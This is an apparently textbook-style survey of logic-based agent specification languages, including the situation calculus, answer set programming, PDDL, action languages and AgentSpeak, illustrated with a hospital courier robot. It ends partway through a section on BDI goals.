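# Logic-Based and Probabilistic Specification Languages for Autonomous Agents

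## What an agent specification contains

An autonomous agent is a computer system that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each step. An agent specification is a formal text that states what the agent's actions do, what the agent should achieve and what it must not do. Designers write specifications in logic so that a computer can reason over the same text they read and argue about.

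Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling (2004), in *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, surveyed six such languages. They describe three uses of formal methods in building agents: specifying a system, programming it directly, and verifying that the finished system meets its specification. For direct programming, they considered most executable logic languages of the time fit only for simple prototypes, because the languages ran slowly and scaled badly. Still, an executable specification already serves as a prototype, and running it exposes mistakes early.

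John McCarthy began this line of work in 1963 with the situation calculus, a logical notation for describing how actions change the world. The first version of Prolog, a general-purpose logic programming language, followed at Marseille in 1972. Languages made for agents came in the 1990s. AgentSpeak (1996) is built around an agent's beliefs, goals and plans, while Golog (1997) programs take their basic steps from a situation-calculus description. In *Answer Set Programming* (2019), Lifschitz dates answer set programming, a second style of logic programming, to 1999. ProbLog appeared in 2007 and is one of the probabilistic extensions of Prolog listed in *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel et al., 2022).

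Agents that use a large language model to choose their actions have renewed interest in such languages, because rules outside the model can block a forbidden action even though nobody can reliably predict what the model will attempt. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues demonstrate this in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). Two other recent papers try Datalog, a restricted relative of Prolog. In *Cache the Knowledge, Not Just the Prompt* (2026), the agent writes its own queries in Datalog. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) adds probabilities to a Datalog record of the agent's run to check it against a policy.

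### The courier robot

A courier robot carries medicine from a hospital pharmacy to a ward through a corridor, which it must not enter while the corridor is in use. Each attempt to cross has three possible outcomes: the robot succeeds (probability 0.8), stays where it was and can try again (0.15), or is stranded permanently (0.05).

A specification for this robot can contain action effects, goals, probabilities and utilities. The part called the action theory gives each action's preconditions and effects. For crossing, the robot has to be at the pharmacy with the medicine on board, and a successful crossing puts the robot and the medicine on the ward. "The robot is at the pharmacy" and "the corridor is in use" are fluents, statements about the world whose truth can change when an agent acts.

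"The medicine is on the ward" is a declarative goal because it describes a state to reach without giving the steps. The specification should include the ban on entering a corridor in use alongside the goal, as a limit on how the robot may achieve it.

Without the probabilities, the action theory could only list the three possible outcomes of a crossing, and could not distinguish a one-in-twenty chance of losing the robot from a one-in-a-million chance. Utilities are numbers for how good or bad each outcome is. The goal alone doesn't determine whether the robot should risk the crossing or wait for a porter to carry the medicine, so someone has to assign a utility to a late dose and another to a lost robot. A specification need not contain all four parts, and many useful ones contain no numbers.

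A property is a formula that a verifier tries to prove about the agent or a model of it. Two properties of a courier robot are "the robot is never in the corridor while the corridor is in use" and "the medicine reaches the ward with probability at least 0.9". The specification and the way the robot chooses its actions together determine whether a property holds. For example, "the medicine always arrives" is false when crossing is the robot's only way to deliver, because one possible run strands it on its first attempt.

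A safety proof is circular if the action theory already assumes the property to be proved. Suppose the designer makes "the corridor is not in use" a precondition of crossing. Then no run of the model contains a crossing into a corridor in use, so the proof succeeds whatever the robot's program does. A real robot with a dirty sensor can still drive into an occupied corridor. The proof does test the program if the action theory instead allows the robot to enter at any time, as the hardware does, and leaves it to the program to hold back.

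Ancona, Briola and colleagues (2026), in *25 Years of Declarative Agent Technologies in Italy*, define formal verification as checking whether a system, or a model of the system, meets its specifications. A proof about a model applies to the system only as far as the model is accurate. Like many others, they use "specification" for what the verifier checks against. "Property" is less ambiguous, because the description of the agent's actions is also a specification. Model checking is one way to decide whether a property holds, and it covers every reachable state or run of a model, while testing covers only some of them.

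### States, strategies and Markov decision processes

A state is everything a model records about the world at one moment. For the courier, this might be the robot's position and whether the corridor is in use. An action is something the agent can choose to do, such as attempting to cross or waiting. A strategy is a choice of actions, or a rule that gives an action for each state, such as "cross if the corridor is free, otherwise wait". The specification describes what crossing does, and the strategy determines when the robot tries to cross.

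A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A reward is the utility the agent receives on a single step.

The courier's story gives no probability for the corridor filling up or emptying, so the simplest MDP covers a period when the corridor stays free. It has three states: at the pharmacy, on the ward, and stranded. Attempting to cross from the pharmacy leads to the ward with probability 0.8, back to the pharmacy with probability 0.15, and to the stranded state with probability 0.05. Once stranded, the robot stays stranded whatever it does. A complete MDP would also need rewards, which the story has not yet specified.

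Under the condition that only the present state and action count, a fourth attempt has the same 0.8 probability of success as the first, regardless of earlier failures. If every failed attempt drained the battery and a weak battery made crossing harder, the three-state model would be wrong. The usual fix is to add the battery level to the state, which restores the condition but makes the model bigger.

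### Facts, rules and queries

A logic program is a set of facts and if-then rules from which a computer derives answers to queries. Lifschitz introduces the idea with a program that picks out the countries with more inhabitants than the United Kingdom, using populations in millions from 2015:

```
size(france,65).  size(germany,83).  size(italy,61).  size(uk,64).

large(C) :- size(C,S1), size(uk,S2), S1 > S2.
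```

The top line holds four facts, and the line below it is a rule. The sign `:-` means "if", the part to its left is the head, and the part to its right is the body. Commas in the body mean "and", and a full stop ends each fact or rule. Capitalized words are variables, and words that start with a small letter name particular things or relations. The rule means that a country C is large if its size is S1, the size of the UK is S2, and S1 is greater than S2. It holds for all values of its variables, which are not storage cells that the program fills and overwrites, as they are in most programming languages.

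A query is a question put to the program. Given `?- large(C).`, a Prolog system looks for a value of C that makes the statement derivable. It works backwards from the query to the facts, finding a rule whose head matches the query and then trying to prove the conditions in the body from left to right. The condition `size(C,S1)` first matches the fact about France, which sets C to `france` and S1 to 65. Then `size(uk,S2)` sets S2 to 64, the comparison 65 > 64 succeeds, and the system prints `C = france`. If the user asks for another answer, the system backs up to the last point where it had an alternative and tries Germany, which succeeds because 83 is greater than 64. Italy, at 61, and the UK, at 64, both fail the comparison, and the system reports that there are no more answers.

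Körner and colleagues count this depth-first search for a proof among the features that any Prolog must have. The search is fast, but it may never end if a rule's conditions are in the wrong order. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2009), in the primer *Answer Set Programming*, swap two conditions in one rule of a short Prolog program for reversing lists. The rule's logical meaning stays the same, since "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A", yet Prolog now searches forever on one of their queries. Anyone who writes a specification in Prolog therefore has to think about how the system will search as well as what is true.

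### Negation and the closed-world assumption

Rules often need to mention what is *not* the case. Eiter and colleagues use this example:

```
man(dilbert).
single(X) :- man(X), not husband(X).
husband(X) :- fail.
```

The condition `fail` never succeeds, so the last rule can never prove that anyone is a husband. Given the query `single(X)`, Prolog returns `dilbert`. It reaches the condition `not husband(dilbert)`, tries to prove `husband(dilbert)`, and fails, so it accepts the negation. This is called negation as failure, in which `not p` holds when the attempt to prove `p` ends without a proof. (Many Prolog systems write `\+` in place of `not`.) Adding the fact `husband(dilbert)` removes the conclusion that Dilbert is single. In ordinary mathematical logic, new premises never invalidate earlier conclusions, but an agent that revises its view of a changing world needs a logic in which they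 can.

Negation as failure rests on the closed-world assumption that whatever the program cannot derive is false. People rely on this assumption daily. Fodor's *Logic Programming Negation* gives the example of a timetable that lists a train from Stony Brook to New York at 9:10. No entry states that there is no train at 9:11, but passengers can correctly infer this because the timetable lists every train.

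The courier's record of the corridor may not be complete in that way. Suppose a rule lets the robot enter if the corridor is *not* in use, and a sensor reports whether it is. When the sensor breaks, no report arrives, the program cannot derive that the corridor is in use, and the robot goes in. Treating a missing fact as false can also err on the safe side. One of the example rules from Palumbo and colleagues denies a protected software call when no approval is on record, so a lost record blocks a legitimate call, which is only a nuisance. When reading any rule that contains `not`, it therefore helps to ask what happens if the missing fact is missing by accident.

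Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, proposed a remedy. They saw it as an important limitation that logic programs could not deal directly with incomplete information, and they added a second negation, which answer set programs write as a minus sign. In their reading `not p` means that p is not known to be true, while `-p` means that p is false. A query then has three possible answers: yes if the program derives `p`, no if it derives `-p`, and unknown if it derives neither. For the courier the safe rule lets the robot enter only when the program derives that the corridor is not in use. A dead sensor leaves the answer at "unknown", and the robot waits. Where a record really is complete, the designer can restore the closed-world assumption for that one relation with a single rule, `-p :- not p.`

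### Searching for a proof, searching for a model

Negation also brings out the difference between Prolog and answer set programming (ASP). Eiter and colleagues keep the first two lines of their example and replace the last one, so that the two relations depend on each other:

```
husband(X) :- man(X), not single(X).
```

To prove that Dilbert is single, Prolog must fail to prove that he is a husband. To check whether he is a husband, it must first check whether he is single, so it loops forever.

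An answer set solver, the kind of program that runs ASP, needs no query. It looks for whole sets of statements that fit the program, known as stable models or answer sets. The test for a candidate set goes as follows. Delete every rule containing `not a` for some `a` in the candidate. Strike out the remaining `not` conditions, since the candidate makes them true. Then derive everything that follows from what is left. If the result is exactly the candidate, the candidate is a stable model. Here is the test for the four candidates that contain the fact about Dilbert:

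| Candidate | What remains of the program | What follows | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| man, single | man; single if man | man, single | yes |
| man, husband | man; husband if man | man, husband | yes |
| man | man; single if man; husband if man | man, single, husband | no |
| man, single, husband | man | man | no |

The program has two stable models, and both are equally correct. Marek and Truszczynski based a programming method on this in *Stable models and an alternative logic programming paradigm*. A program describes a family of stable models, each of which encodes one solution to a problem. Programmers typically write some rules that generate candidates and others that eliminate the bad ones. The choice rule `{p; q}.` lets the solver include or omit each of p and q, which gives four models: neither, p alone, q alone, and both. Adding `:- p, q.`, a rule with an empty head, forbids p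 and q together and leaves three. If the candidates are sequences of actions and the constraints eliminate those that miss the goal, every remaining model contains a plan.

In *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, Lierler (2024) distinguishes this reading from an older one, in which a stable model is a set of beliefs that a rational agent might hold. The reading affects how an agent should use several models. If each model is a plan, the agent needs only one, but if each is a possible view of the world, the courier should enter the corridor only when "not in use" holds in all of them. Eiter and colleagues call this cautious reasoning.

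This freedom from search order requires more computation. Solvers first replace each variable with every constant that could stand in its place, which can make the program exponentially larger. Even after that step, deciding whether a program has any stable model is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Dyoub, Costantini and De Gasperis (2018), in *Answer set programming and agents*, also find ASP too rigid to run a whole agent that must react to events. They would use it as a module for tasks such as planning, inside an agent written in a more flexible language.

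## Describing what actions change

To translate the courier's action theory from English into logic, a designer needs a way to refer to the world before and after an action. The situation calculus provides one. In *Actions*, Brachman and Levesque (2005) treat a situation as a possible history of the world. The constant `S0` is the initial situation, before any action, and `do(a,s)` is the situation that results from doing action `a` in situation `s`. So `do(cross,do(load,S0))` is the situation after the courier has loaded the medicine and then crossed. Every fluent takes a situation as its last argument, so `Holding(S0)` means that the courier has the medicine on board at the start.

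Give the courier four actions (`load`, `cross`, `unload`, and `return` for the trip back) and four fluents (`AtPharmacy`, `AtWard`, `Holding`, and `InUse` for the corridor). For the moment crossing always succeeds, because the standard axioms cover only actions with a single definite outcome. A special symbol, `Poss`, marks when an action is possible, and each action gets one precondition axiom:

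```
Poss(load,s)    ≡  AtPharmacy(s) ∧ ¬Holding(s)
Poss(cross,s)   ≡  AtPharmacy(s) ∧ Holding(s)
Poss(unload,s)  ≡  AtWard(s) ∧ Holding(s)
Poss(return,s)  ≡  AtWard(s)
```

Here `≡` means "exactly when", `∧` "and", `∨` "or", and `¬` "not". The condition for crossing deliberately leaves out the corridor, because a ban written here would make a later safety proof circular.

No list of preconditions is complete, because nobody can write down every obstacle to an action. A flat tyre or a locked fire door, for example, would also stop a crossing. McCarthy raised this qualification problem in 1977. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, treat it as a problem of modelling rather than notation, since the designer has to decide which obstacles to include whichever language is then used.

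Loading makes `Holding` true and unloading makes it false. Crossing makes `AtWard` true and `AtPharmacy` false, and returning reverses both. These effects require six effect axioms, the shortest of which is `Holding(do(load,s))`.

### The frame problem

From these axioms a computer cannot derive that the robot is still at the pharmacy after loading. Logic leaves open whatever the axioms do not settle, so they are compatible with a world in which picking up the medicine moves the robot to the ward. To exclude that world the designer has to add a frame axiom, a statement of what an action leaves alone:

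```
AtPharmacy(s) → AtPharmacy(do(load,s))
```

Four actions and four fluents make sixteen pairs, and the effect axioms cover six of them. Each of the other ten needs two frame axioms, one for a true fluent that stays true and one for a false fluent that stays false, so the courier needs twenty in total. Brachman and Levesque estimate that A actions and F fluents require about 2 × A × F frame axioms, which comes to 100,000 for a robot with 100 actions and 500 fluents. This is the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes described in 1969.

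Early attempts replaced the frame axioms with the default assumption that as little as possible changes. Hanks and McDermott found a counterexample in 1986, the Yale Shooting Problem, which Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues retell. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots a person who was alive at the start. The default allows the expected story, in which the victim dies, but also one in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the victim survives. Each story contains one departure from "nothing changes", so the default gives no reason to prefer either.

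### Reiter's successor state axioms

Ray Reiter's solution, from 1991, uses no defaults. Brachman and Levesque derive it from the effect axioms as follows. For each fluent F, collect everything that makes it true into one condition, P, and everything that makes it false into another, N. For `Holding`, P is "a = load" and N is "a = unload". The effect axioms then shrink to two lines:

```
P(a,s) → F(do(a,s))
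N(a,s) → ¬F(do(a,s))
```

Now assume that these lists are complete. If F was false and an action made it true, P must have held, and if F was true and an action made it false, N must have held:

```
¬F(s) ∧ F(do(a,s)) → P(a,s)
F(s) ∧ ¬F(do(a,s)) → N(a,s)
```

These are frame axioms in another form, since the lower line is equivalent to "if F was true and N does not hold, F stays true". The idea predates Reiter. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* credits Andrew Haas with a 1987 axiom of this kind: if a robot stops holding an object, it must have put the object down.

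Two more assumptions finish the job. P and N never hold together, and different action names stand for different actions. The four lines are then equivalent to a single one, the successor state axiom:

```
F(do(a,s)) ≡ P(a,s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a,s))
```

F is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. For the courier:

```
AtWard(do(a,s))      ≡  a = cross  ∨ (AtWard(s) ∧ a ≠ return)
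AtPharmacy(do(a,s))  ≡  a = return ∨ (AtPharmacy(s) ∧ a ≠ cross)
Holding(do(a,s))     ≡  a = load   ∨ (Holding(s) ∧ a ≠ unload)
InUse(do(a,s))       ≡  InUse(s)
```

Four axioms replace twenty-six because the variable a ranges over all actions. The condition "a ≠ unload" therefore covers every action that leaves the medicine where it is, including any the designer adds later.

None of the robot's actions affect the corridor, so under the completeness assumption, if `InUse` is true at the start, it stays true forever. Porters come and go in a real hospital, but the theory has no action for them. Brachman and Levesque list the lack of such outside events among the limits of the basic calculus, along with the lack of time and simultaneous actions.

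Brachman and Levesque assume that few actions affect each fluent, which keeps the axioms compact and is true of the courier. *Situation Calculus by Term Rewriting* (2020) objects that thousands or millions of actions might influence one fluent, which would make its axiom huge. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, criticizes the axioms for solving only the representational half of the problem. They make it easy to state what stays the same, but a program that reasons with them still has to carry each unchanged fact forward one action at a time.

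### STRIPS and PDDL

STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, avoids frame axioms by convention. An action has a precondition, an add list of facts it makes true and a delete list of facts it makes false. Any fact on neither list keeps its value. The usual notation for such actions today is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which crossing looks like this:

```
(:action cross
  :precondition (and (at-pharmacy) (holding))
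  :effect (and (at-ward) (not (at-pharmacy))))
```

*Pddl* (Howe, Knoblock and colleagues, 1998) documented the language for a planning competition, in the hope that a common notation would let researchers compare planners on the same problems. According to Linköping University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, almost all new planners support some subset of it. Each PDDL file declares the features it needs, and a designer should check that the planner supports them before relying on anything beyond plain STRIPS. Actions in the original language are instantaneous. *PDDL2.1* (2011) adds durations and numeric fluents.

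The best argument for PDDL is that planners for it are readily available. Its main drawback is that classical PDDL makes the closed-world assumption about every fact, so a courier that does not know whether the corridor is in use cannot represent that uncertainty. In the situation calculus, the designer can leave `InUse(S0)` unspecified, and only conclusions that hold whether or not the corridor is in use will follow.

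### Indirect effects and the action languages

A fifth fluent, `MedOnWard`, represents the declarative goal that the medicine is on the ward. Crossing makes it true, but only because the medicine is on the robot. Having to list every such indirect effect under every action is the ramification problem, the counterpart of the frame problem for things that do change. Reiter's method does not help by itself. As *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* points out, it assumes that no constraints link the fluents, so the designer has to work each indirect effect into the successor state axioms by hand.

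PDDL handles this with derived predicates, whose values come from rules and never directly from actions. An example from IPC-4, the 2004 planning competition, is one block being "above" another, which is derived from which blocks sit directly on others. However, a derived predicate depends only on the current state, not on what happened earlier. If `MedOnWard` means only "the robot is on the ward and holding the medicine", it becomes false as soon as the robot unloads, even though the medicine is still on the ward.

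The action languages, a family of small notations that read almost like English, handle this better. Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *Action Languages*, define several of them by the transitions that a description allows between states. Language A has one kind of statement, `cross causes AtWard`, with an optional condition after "if". Language B adds static laws, which link fluents regardless of the action:

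```
MedOnWard if AtWard, Holding
```

In B, a new state must consist of exactly the action's direct effects, the facts that carry over unchanged, and whatever the static laws derive from these. When the robot crosses a free corridor, the direct effects are `AtWard` and `¬AtPharmacy`, the facts that carry over are `Holding` and `¬InUse`, and the static law adds `MedOnWard`. Together, these account for all five fluents. If the robot then unloads, `MedOnWard` carries over like any other fact.

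The static law works in only one direction. An ordinary implication would also support the reverse inference that if the robot is on the ward and the medicine is not, the robot is no longer holding it. The formula would then be satisfied even if the medicine disappeared from the tray in the corridor. B rules this out because nothing in the description causes `¬Holding`.

Language B assumes that every fluent keeps its value unless something changes it. Gelfond and Lifschitz give the counterexample of a paper cup with a hole, which is empty unless someone has just filled it. In language C, the designer chooses whether to assume inertia for each fluent. If the designer replaces the inertia statement for `InUse` with `default InUse` and `default ¬InUse`, the corridor is no longer frozen and may fill or empty at any step. C also allows simultaneous actions.

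C makes it difficult to write recursive definitions, such as defining a room as reachable if a door connects it to a reachable room. Lee, Lifschitz and Yang, in *Action Language BC*, designed BC to allow both recursion and a free choice of defaults. One of their examples is a container that holds 10 units and leaks 3 per step. Someone refills it at step 3, and the solver returns the amounts 10, 7, 4, 1, 10, 7, 4, 1, 0, 0. A robot's battery would behave similarly. *Action Language BC+* (2025) presents a further extension that can embed the earlier languages.

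### Time steps and clock times

Lee and colleagues define BC by translating it into answer set programs in which every fact carries a step number. A designer can also write such a program directly. For the courier's location, with n steps, it needs five rules:

```
at(ward,T+1)      :- cross(T).
at(pharmacy,T+1)  :- return(T).
{at(P,T+1)}       :- at(P,T), T<n.
:- at(pharmacy,T), at(ward,T).
:- not at(pharmacy,T), not at(ward,T), T=0..n.
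```

The choice rule in the middle expresses inertia by allowing the robot to remain where it was. The last two rules require it to be in exactly one place. If the robot crosses, the program derives that it is in the ward. Having it in the pharmacy as well would violate a constraint, so the solver drops the old location. If nothing happens, the old location is the only one available, so the solver has to keep it.

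This encoding lets a designer use the same rules for planning, prediction and diagnosis by changing which facts are fixed in advance. The drawback is that someone must choose the number of steps, n, beforehand. If a solver finds no plan in ten steps, there may still be one in eleven.

The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, is more natural for recording what actually happened. The designer states which events start a fluent and which end it, and supplies a list of events with clock times. A fluent holds at a given time if an earlier event started it and no event in between ended it. If the list contains "load at 9:00" and "unload at 9:12", the designer can infer that the courier was holding the medicine at 9:05. The basic situation calculus has no clock, and its formulas describe what would be true after some actions, not which actions took place.

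### Regression: rewriting the question

Suppose the courier plans to load and then cross. Will it be on the ward with the medicine? Regression answers by removing the actions from the question one at a time, last action first, until only the initial situation is left. The question is:

```
AtWard(do(cross,do(load,S0))) ∧ Holding(do(cross,do(load,S0)))
```

The last action is `cross`. Putting it into the successor state axiom for `AtWard` gives "cross = cross", which is true, so the left half of the question disappears. Putting it into the axiom for `Holding` gives:

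```
cross = load ∨ (Holding(do(load,S0)) ∧ cross ≠ unload)
```

Crossing is neither loading nor unloading, so the question reduces to `Holding(do(load,S0))`. Applying the axiom for `Holding` again, with `load` as the action, gives `load = load`, so the whole question simplifies to "true".

That answer holds even for a robot that starts on the ward and so cannot load the medicine, because the regression so far shows what would be true after the two actions, not whether the robot can perform them. Brachman and Levesque treat these as separate tasks, projection and legality. Regressing each action's preconditions to the initial situation tests legality. Loading requires `AtPharmacy(S0) ∧ ¬Holding(S0)`, which is already about the initial situation. Crossing requires the robot to be at the pharmacy and holding the medicine after loading. The location condition regresses to `AtPharmacy(S0)`, since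 loading doesn't move the robot, and the holding condition regresses to "true". The plan therefore works exactly when the robot starts at the pharmacy with an empty tray.

Reiter proved that this rewriting always gives the right answer. However, according to *Logic, Probability and Action* (2020), the rewritten formula can grow exponentially with the number of actions. If each step replaces one fluent with two, twenty actions turn a single condition into about a million. Each new query also needs its own regression, so *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) calls the method impractical when there are many queries.

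Regression can also determine what a robot needs to monitor while it carries out a plan. Regressing the goal through the remaining actions leaves only the conditions that still matter, and the robot can ignore changes in anything else. Derived predicates complicate this because the same one may be true for several reasons. *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (Little and Muise, 2026) uses a sufficient condition instead. It takes the state that the plan expects at each point and picks out a set of basic facts that is enough to make the required derived facts true. In tests, this cut the number of variables to monitor by up to 70%. When the environment changed unexpectedly during execution, the monitor recovered without replanning more than half the time in several domains. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, the monitor may reject a state from which the plan would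 have worked.

If an action has several possible outcomes, it is ambiguous which earlier states lead to a given result. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues distinguish weak regression, which collects the states from which the result is possible, from strong regression, which collects those from which it is certain. If the courier's crossing again has three possible outcomes, weak regression of "on the ward" through one crossing gives "at the pharmacy with the medicine". Strong regression gives no state in which crossing is possible, because any attempt might strand the robot.

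### Progression: updating the state

Progression instead works forward. After each action, the agent replaces its description of the world with a new one and uses that to answer every question. With a complete state, this is the STRIPS update. An agent with partial knowledge has to add the action's effects and then forget the old values, keeping whatever still follows. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the example of someone who goes out without an umbrella and does not know the weather. Afterwards, that person knows that they are outside, that they have no umbrella, and that if it is raining they are not dry.

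Long-lived robots seem to call for progression, but there is an old obstacle. Lin and Reiter proved in 1997 that the updated description may not be expressible in first-order logic, which makes statements about objects. It can require second-order logic, which also quantifies over properties and for which no complete proof method exists. Researchers have since identified classes of actions that avoid the problem. Claßen and Liu (2026), in *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression*, worked out how large the description becomes after one action from each of three classes:

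| Class | What an action may affect | Size of the new description |
|---|---|---|
| Local-effect | Only objects that the action names | Linear |
| Normal | Other objects too, under conditions that mention only locally affected fluents | Quadratic |
| Acyclic | Other objects too, under conditions that may depend on each other without forming a loop | Linear |

For a local-effect action, the exact bound is proportional to 2^c(n + m), where n is the size of the agent's knowledge, m is the size of the successor state axioms, and c is the number of individual facts that the action can affect. With a fixed vocabulary, c cannot exceed a constant, so neither can 2^c. Acyclic actions have a better bound than normal ones, although they are mostly the more general class, because they require more restricted initial knowledge, in which no sentence mentions two different fluents that the action affects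 beyond the objects it names.

Even a small description is useful only if some procedure can answer questions about it, so Claßen and Liu looked at two decidable fragments of first-order logic, in which a procedure always ends with the right answer. One fragment allows at most two variables, and the other allows only "for all" statements, with names for individual objects but no other functions. If the agent's knowledge and the relevant axioms start in either fragment, the result of progression through any of the three kinds of action stays in that fragment. For the "for all" fragment, this improves on a 2018 result by Arenas and colleagues, under which the updated description could be infinite.

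These are worst-case bounds for one action. A constant factor compounds over many actions, so a robot that works all day might have to simplify its description now and then. Answering a question in either fragment can also take exponential time. Claßen and Liu note that implementations and benchmarks are lacking for the full situation calculus, so nobody yet knows how these bounds compare with performance in practice.

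### Faults in an action theory and how they show

A missing effect usually shows up as a plan that is too short. For example, suppose the B description of the courier has its single static law, and the goal is to have the medicine on the ward and the robot back at the pharmacy. The solver returns the plan load, cross, return, which never unloads the medicine. Crossing makes `MedOnWard` true, and nothing makes it false when the robot drives away with the medicine still on board. Adding a second static law, `¬MedOnWard if AtPharmacy, Holding`, fixes this. Another symptom is a fluent that never changes in any run, such as `InUse` in the successor state axioms above.

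A missing precondition can produce a plan that seems correct but fails when the robot executes it. The `load` axiom at the start of this example has this flaw because it requires the robot to be at the pharmacy with an empty tray, but does not require the medicine to be there. After the robot delivers a medicine and returns to the pharmacy, the theory allows it to load that medicine again, even though the medicine is still on the ward. An unnecessary precondition tends to be easier to notice because the planner finds no plan.

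Unintended indirect effects are the most dangerous for safety work. Suppose a designer adds a fluent `InCorridor` and writes the ban on being in a corridor in use as a static law, `¬InUse if InCorridor`. In B, the law acts as a cause, so driving into an occupied corridor empties it, and the property "the robot is never in the corridor while the corridor is in use" holds in every run. If the designer writes the ban as a constraint in C, entering becomes impossible instead, and the property again holds only because of how the ban was encoded. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) notes more generally that when an action's effects contradict the constraints, replacing the old fact and refusing the action are equally consistent repairs. Its update method reports the contradiction and leaves the choice to a separate rule. For the courier, the ban belongs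 outside the action theory, among the properties to prove.

Contradictory effects can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose crossing turns the headlight on at night and off when the battery is low. If crossing is also always possible, the three statements imply that the battery is never low at night, which nobody meant to assert. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues regard any such new law about states as a sign that the action laws are faulty. In Gelfond and Lifschitz's version of language A, crossing instead silently becomes impossible on nights when the battery is low.

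One simple way to test an action description is to count its states. Lee and colleagues run their description of three toy blocks with zero steps and get 13 stable models, one per arrangement. Counting by hand gives the same total: six towers of three, six ways to stack two blocks and leave one on the table, and one way to leave all three there. A higher number would suggest a missing constraint, and a lower one would suggest a law that rules out states it should allow.

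## Stating goals and plans: choosing an agent language

An action theory describes what the courier can do, but not what it should do next. A planner could work that out for each delivery, but the designer often already knows a good procedure, and the corridor may fill up while the courier is partway through a plan. Agent languages let the designer write down these procedures and the conditions for using them.

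Khan (2007), in *Agent Programming Languages with Declarative Goals*, divides these languages into two families. Languages such as Golog are based on reasoning from a logical theory, which makes them expressive and often easy to verify, but slow. In AgentSpeak and similar languages, agents react to events by picking from a library of ready-made plans, which is faster but less expressive.

Most plan-library languages are BDI languages, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the agent's stored facts about the world, desires are its goals, and intentions are the plans it has adopted but not yet finished. The model comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions differ from goals. Someone who intends to deliver a medicine has to work out how, rules out conflicting plans, and tries again if the first attempt fails. BDI languages are good at working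 out how to achieve a goal and at trying again after a failure, but much weaker at ruling out conflicting plans.

### The courier in AgentSpeak

Anand Rao defined AgentSpeak in 1996 as an abstract language. Jason, a Java-based interpreter, runs an extended version of it. A plan has the form `event : context <- body`, and the courier needs two:

```
+!on_ward(med) : at(pharmacy) & not holding
    <- load; !at(ward); unload.

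+!at(ward) : at(pharmacy) & ~in_use
    <- cross.
```

The sign `+!` marks the arrival of a goal. The upper plan handles the goal of getting the medicine onto the ward, and it applies when the robot is at the pharmacy with an empty tray. Its body contains the actions `load` and `unload`, separated by the subgoal `!at(ward)`, which the lower plan handles. In Jason, `~` is the stronger of the two negations, written as a minus sign in answer set programs, so the robot will not cross just because a report is missing.

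Nothing in the program describes what `load` or `cross` does to the world. The agent finds out by looking, after it has acted.

### The reasoning cycle

A BDI interpreter repeats one cycle for as long as the agent runs:

1. Read the sensors and any incoming messages.
2. Update the beliefs to match. Every change of belief is an event, and so is every new goal.
3. Select one event from the queue.
4. Find the plans whose trigger matches the event (the relevant plans), and keep those whose context follows from the agent's beliefs (the applicable plans).
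5. Choose one applicable plan and adopt it. If the event came from outside, the plan starts a new intention. If it came from a subgoal, the plan goes on top of the intention that posted the subgoal.
6. Select one intention and execute one step of its topmost plan.
7. If the step fails, or a goal has no applicable plan, create a failure event.

An intention is thus a stack of unfinished plans. Suppose a nurse requests the medicine while the robot is at the pharmacy and the corridor is free:

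| Cycle | Event | Intention before the step, top plan first | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | new goal `on_ward(med)` | `load; !at(ward); unload` | load the medicine |
| 2 | new belief `holding` (no plan) | `!at(ward); unload` | post the subgoal |
| 3 | new goal `at(ward)` | `cross`, above `unload` | cross |
| 4 | new belief `at(ward)` (no plan) | `unload` | unload |

The interpreter chooses a crossing plan only in cycle 3, when it has more information about the corridor than at the start. Delaying the choice in this way is the design's main advantage in a changing environment.

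The update in step 2 also matters for safety. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent deletes every belief that it no longer perceives. If the corridor sensor fails, the agent loses the belief `~in_use` and the crossing plan is no longer applicable. However, the interpreter checks a plan's context only when it chooses the plan. If the agent alternates between several intentions, cycles may pass between that check and the crossing, and a porter can walk in meanwhile. A designer who wants to prove that the robot never enters an occupied corridor has to deal with this delay, for example by repeating the check immediately before the action.

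Suppose instead that the corridor is in use in cycle 3. The goal `at(ward)` then has no applicable plan, which is one of three causes of failure that Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, distinguish. The others are a failed action and a failed test of a belief. In each case, Jason suspends the intention and creates the event `-!at(ward)`, for which the designer can supply a plan:

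```
-!at(ward) : at(pharmacy) <- .wait(10000); !at(ward).
```

This failure plan waits ten seconds and posts the goal again. Without a plan for the failure event, Jason drops the whole intention and the medicine stays on the tray. When a goal fails, Prolog backtracks and tries the next alternative, but an agent that has driven down a corridor can't return to where it was just by backtracking. Hübner and colleagues therefore also intend failure plans to clean up, for example by undoing the effects of earlier actions before another attempt.

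### When a goal is only a trigger

When a crossing leaves the robot back at the pharmacy, the wheels have still turned and the motor controller reports that it executed the action. The plan for `at(ward)` has reached its end, so the interpreter removes it and moves on to `unload`. That action fails or, worse, the robot puts the medicine down in the pharmacy and the interpreter counts the delivery as a success.

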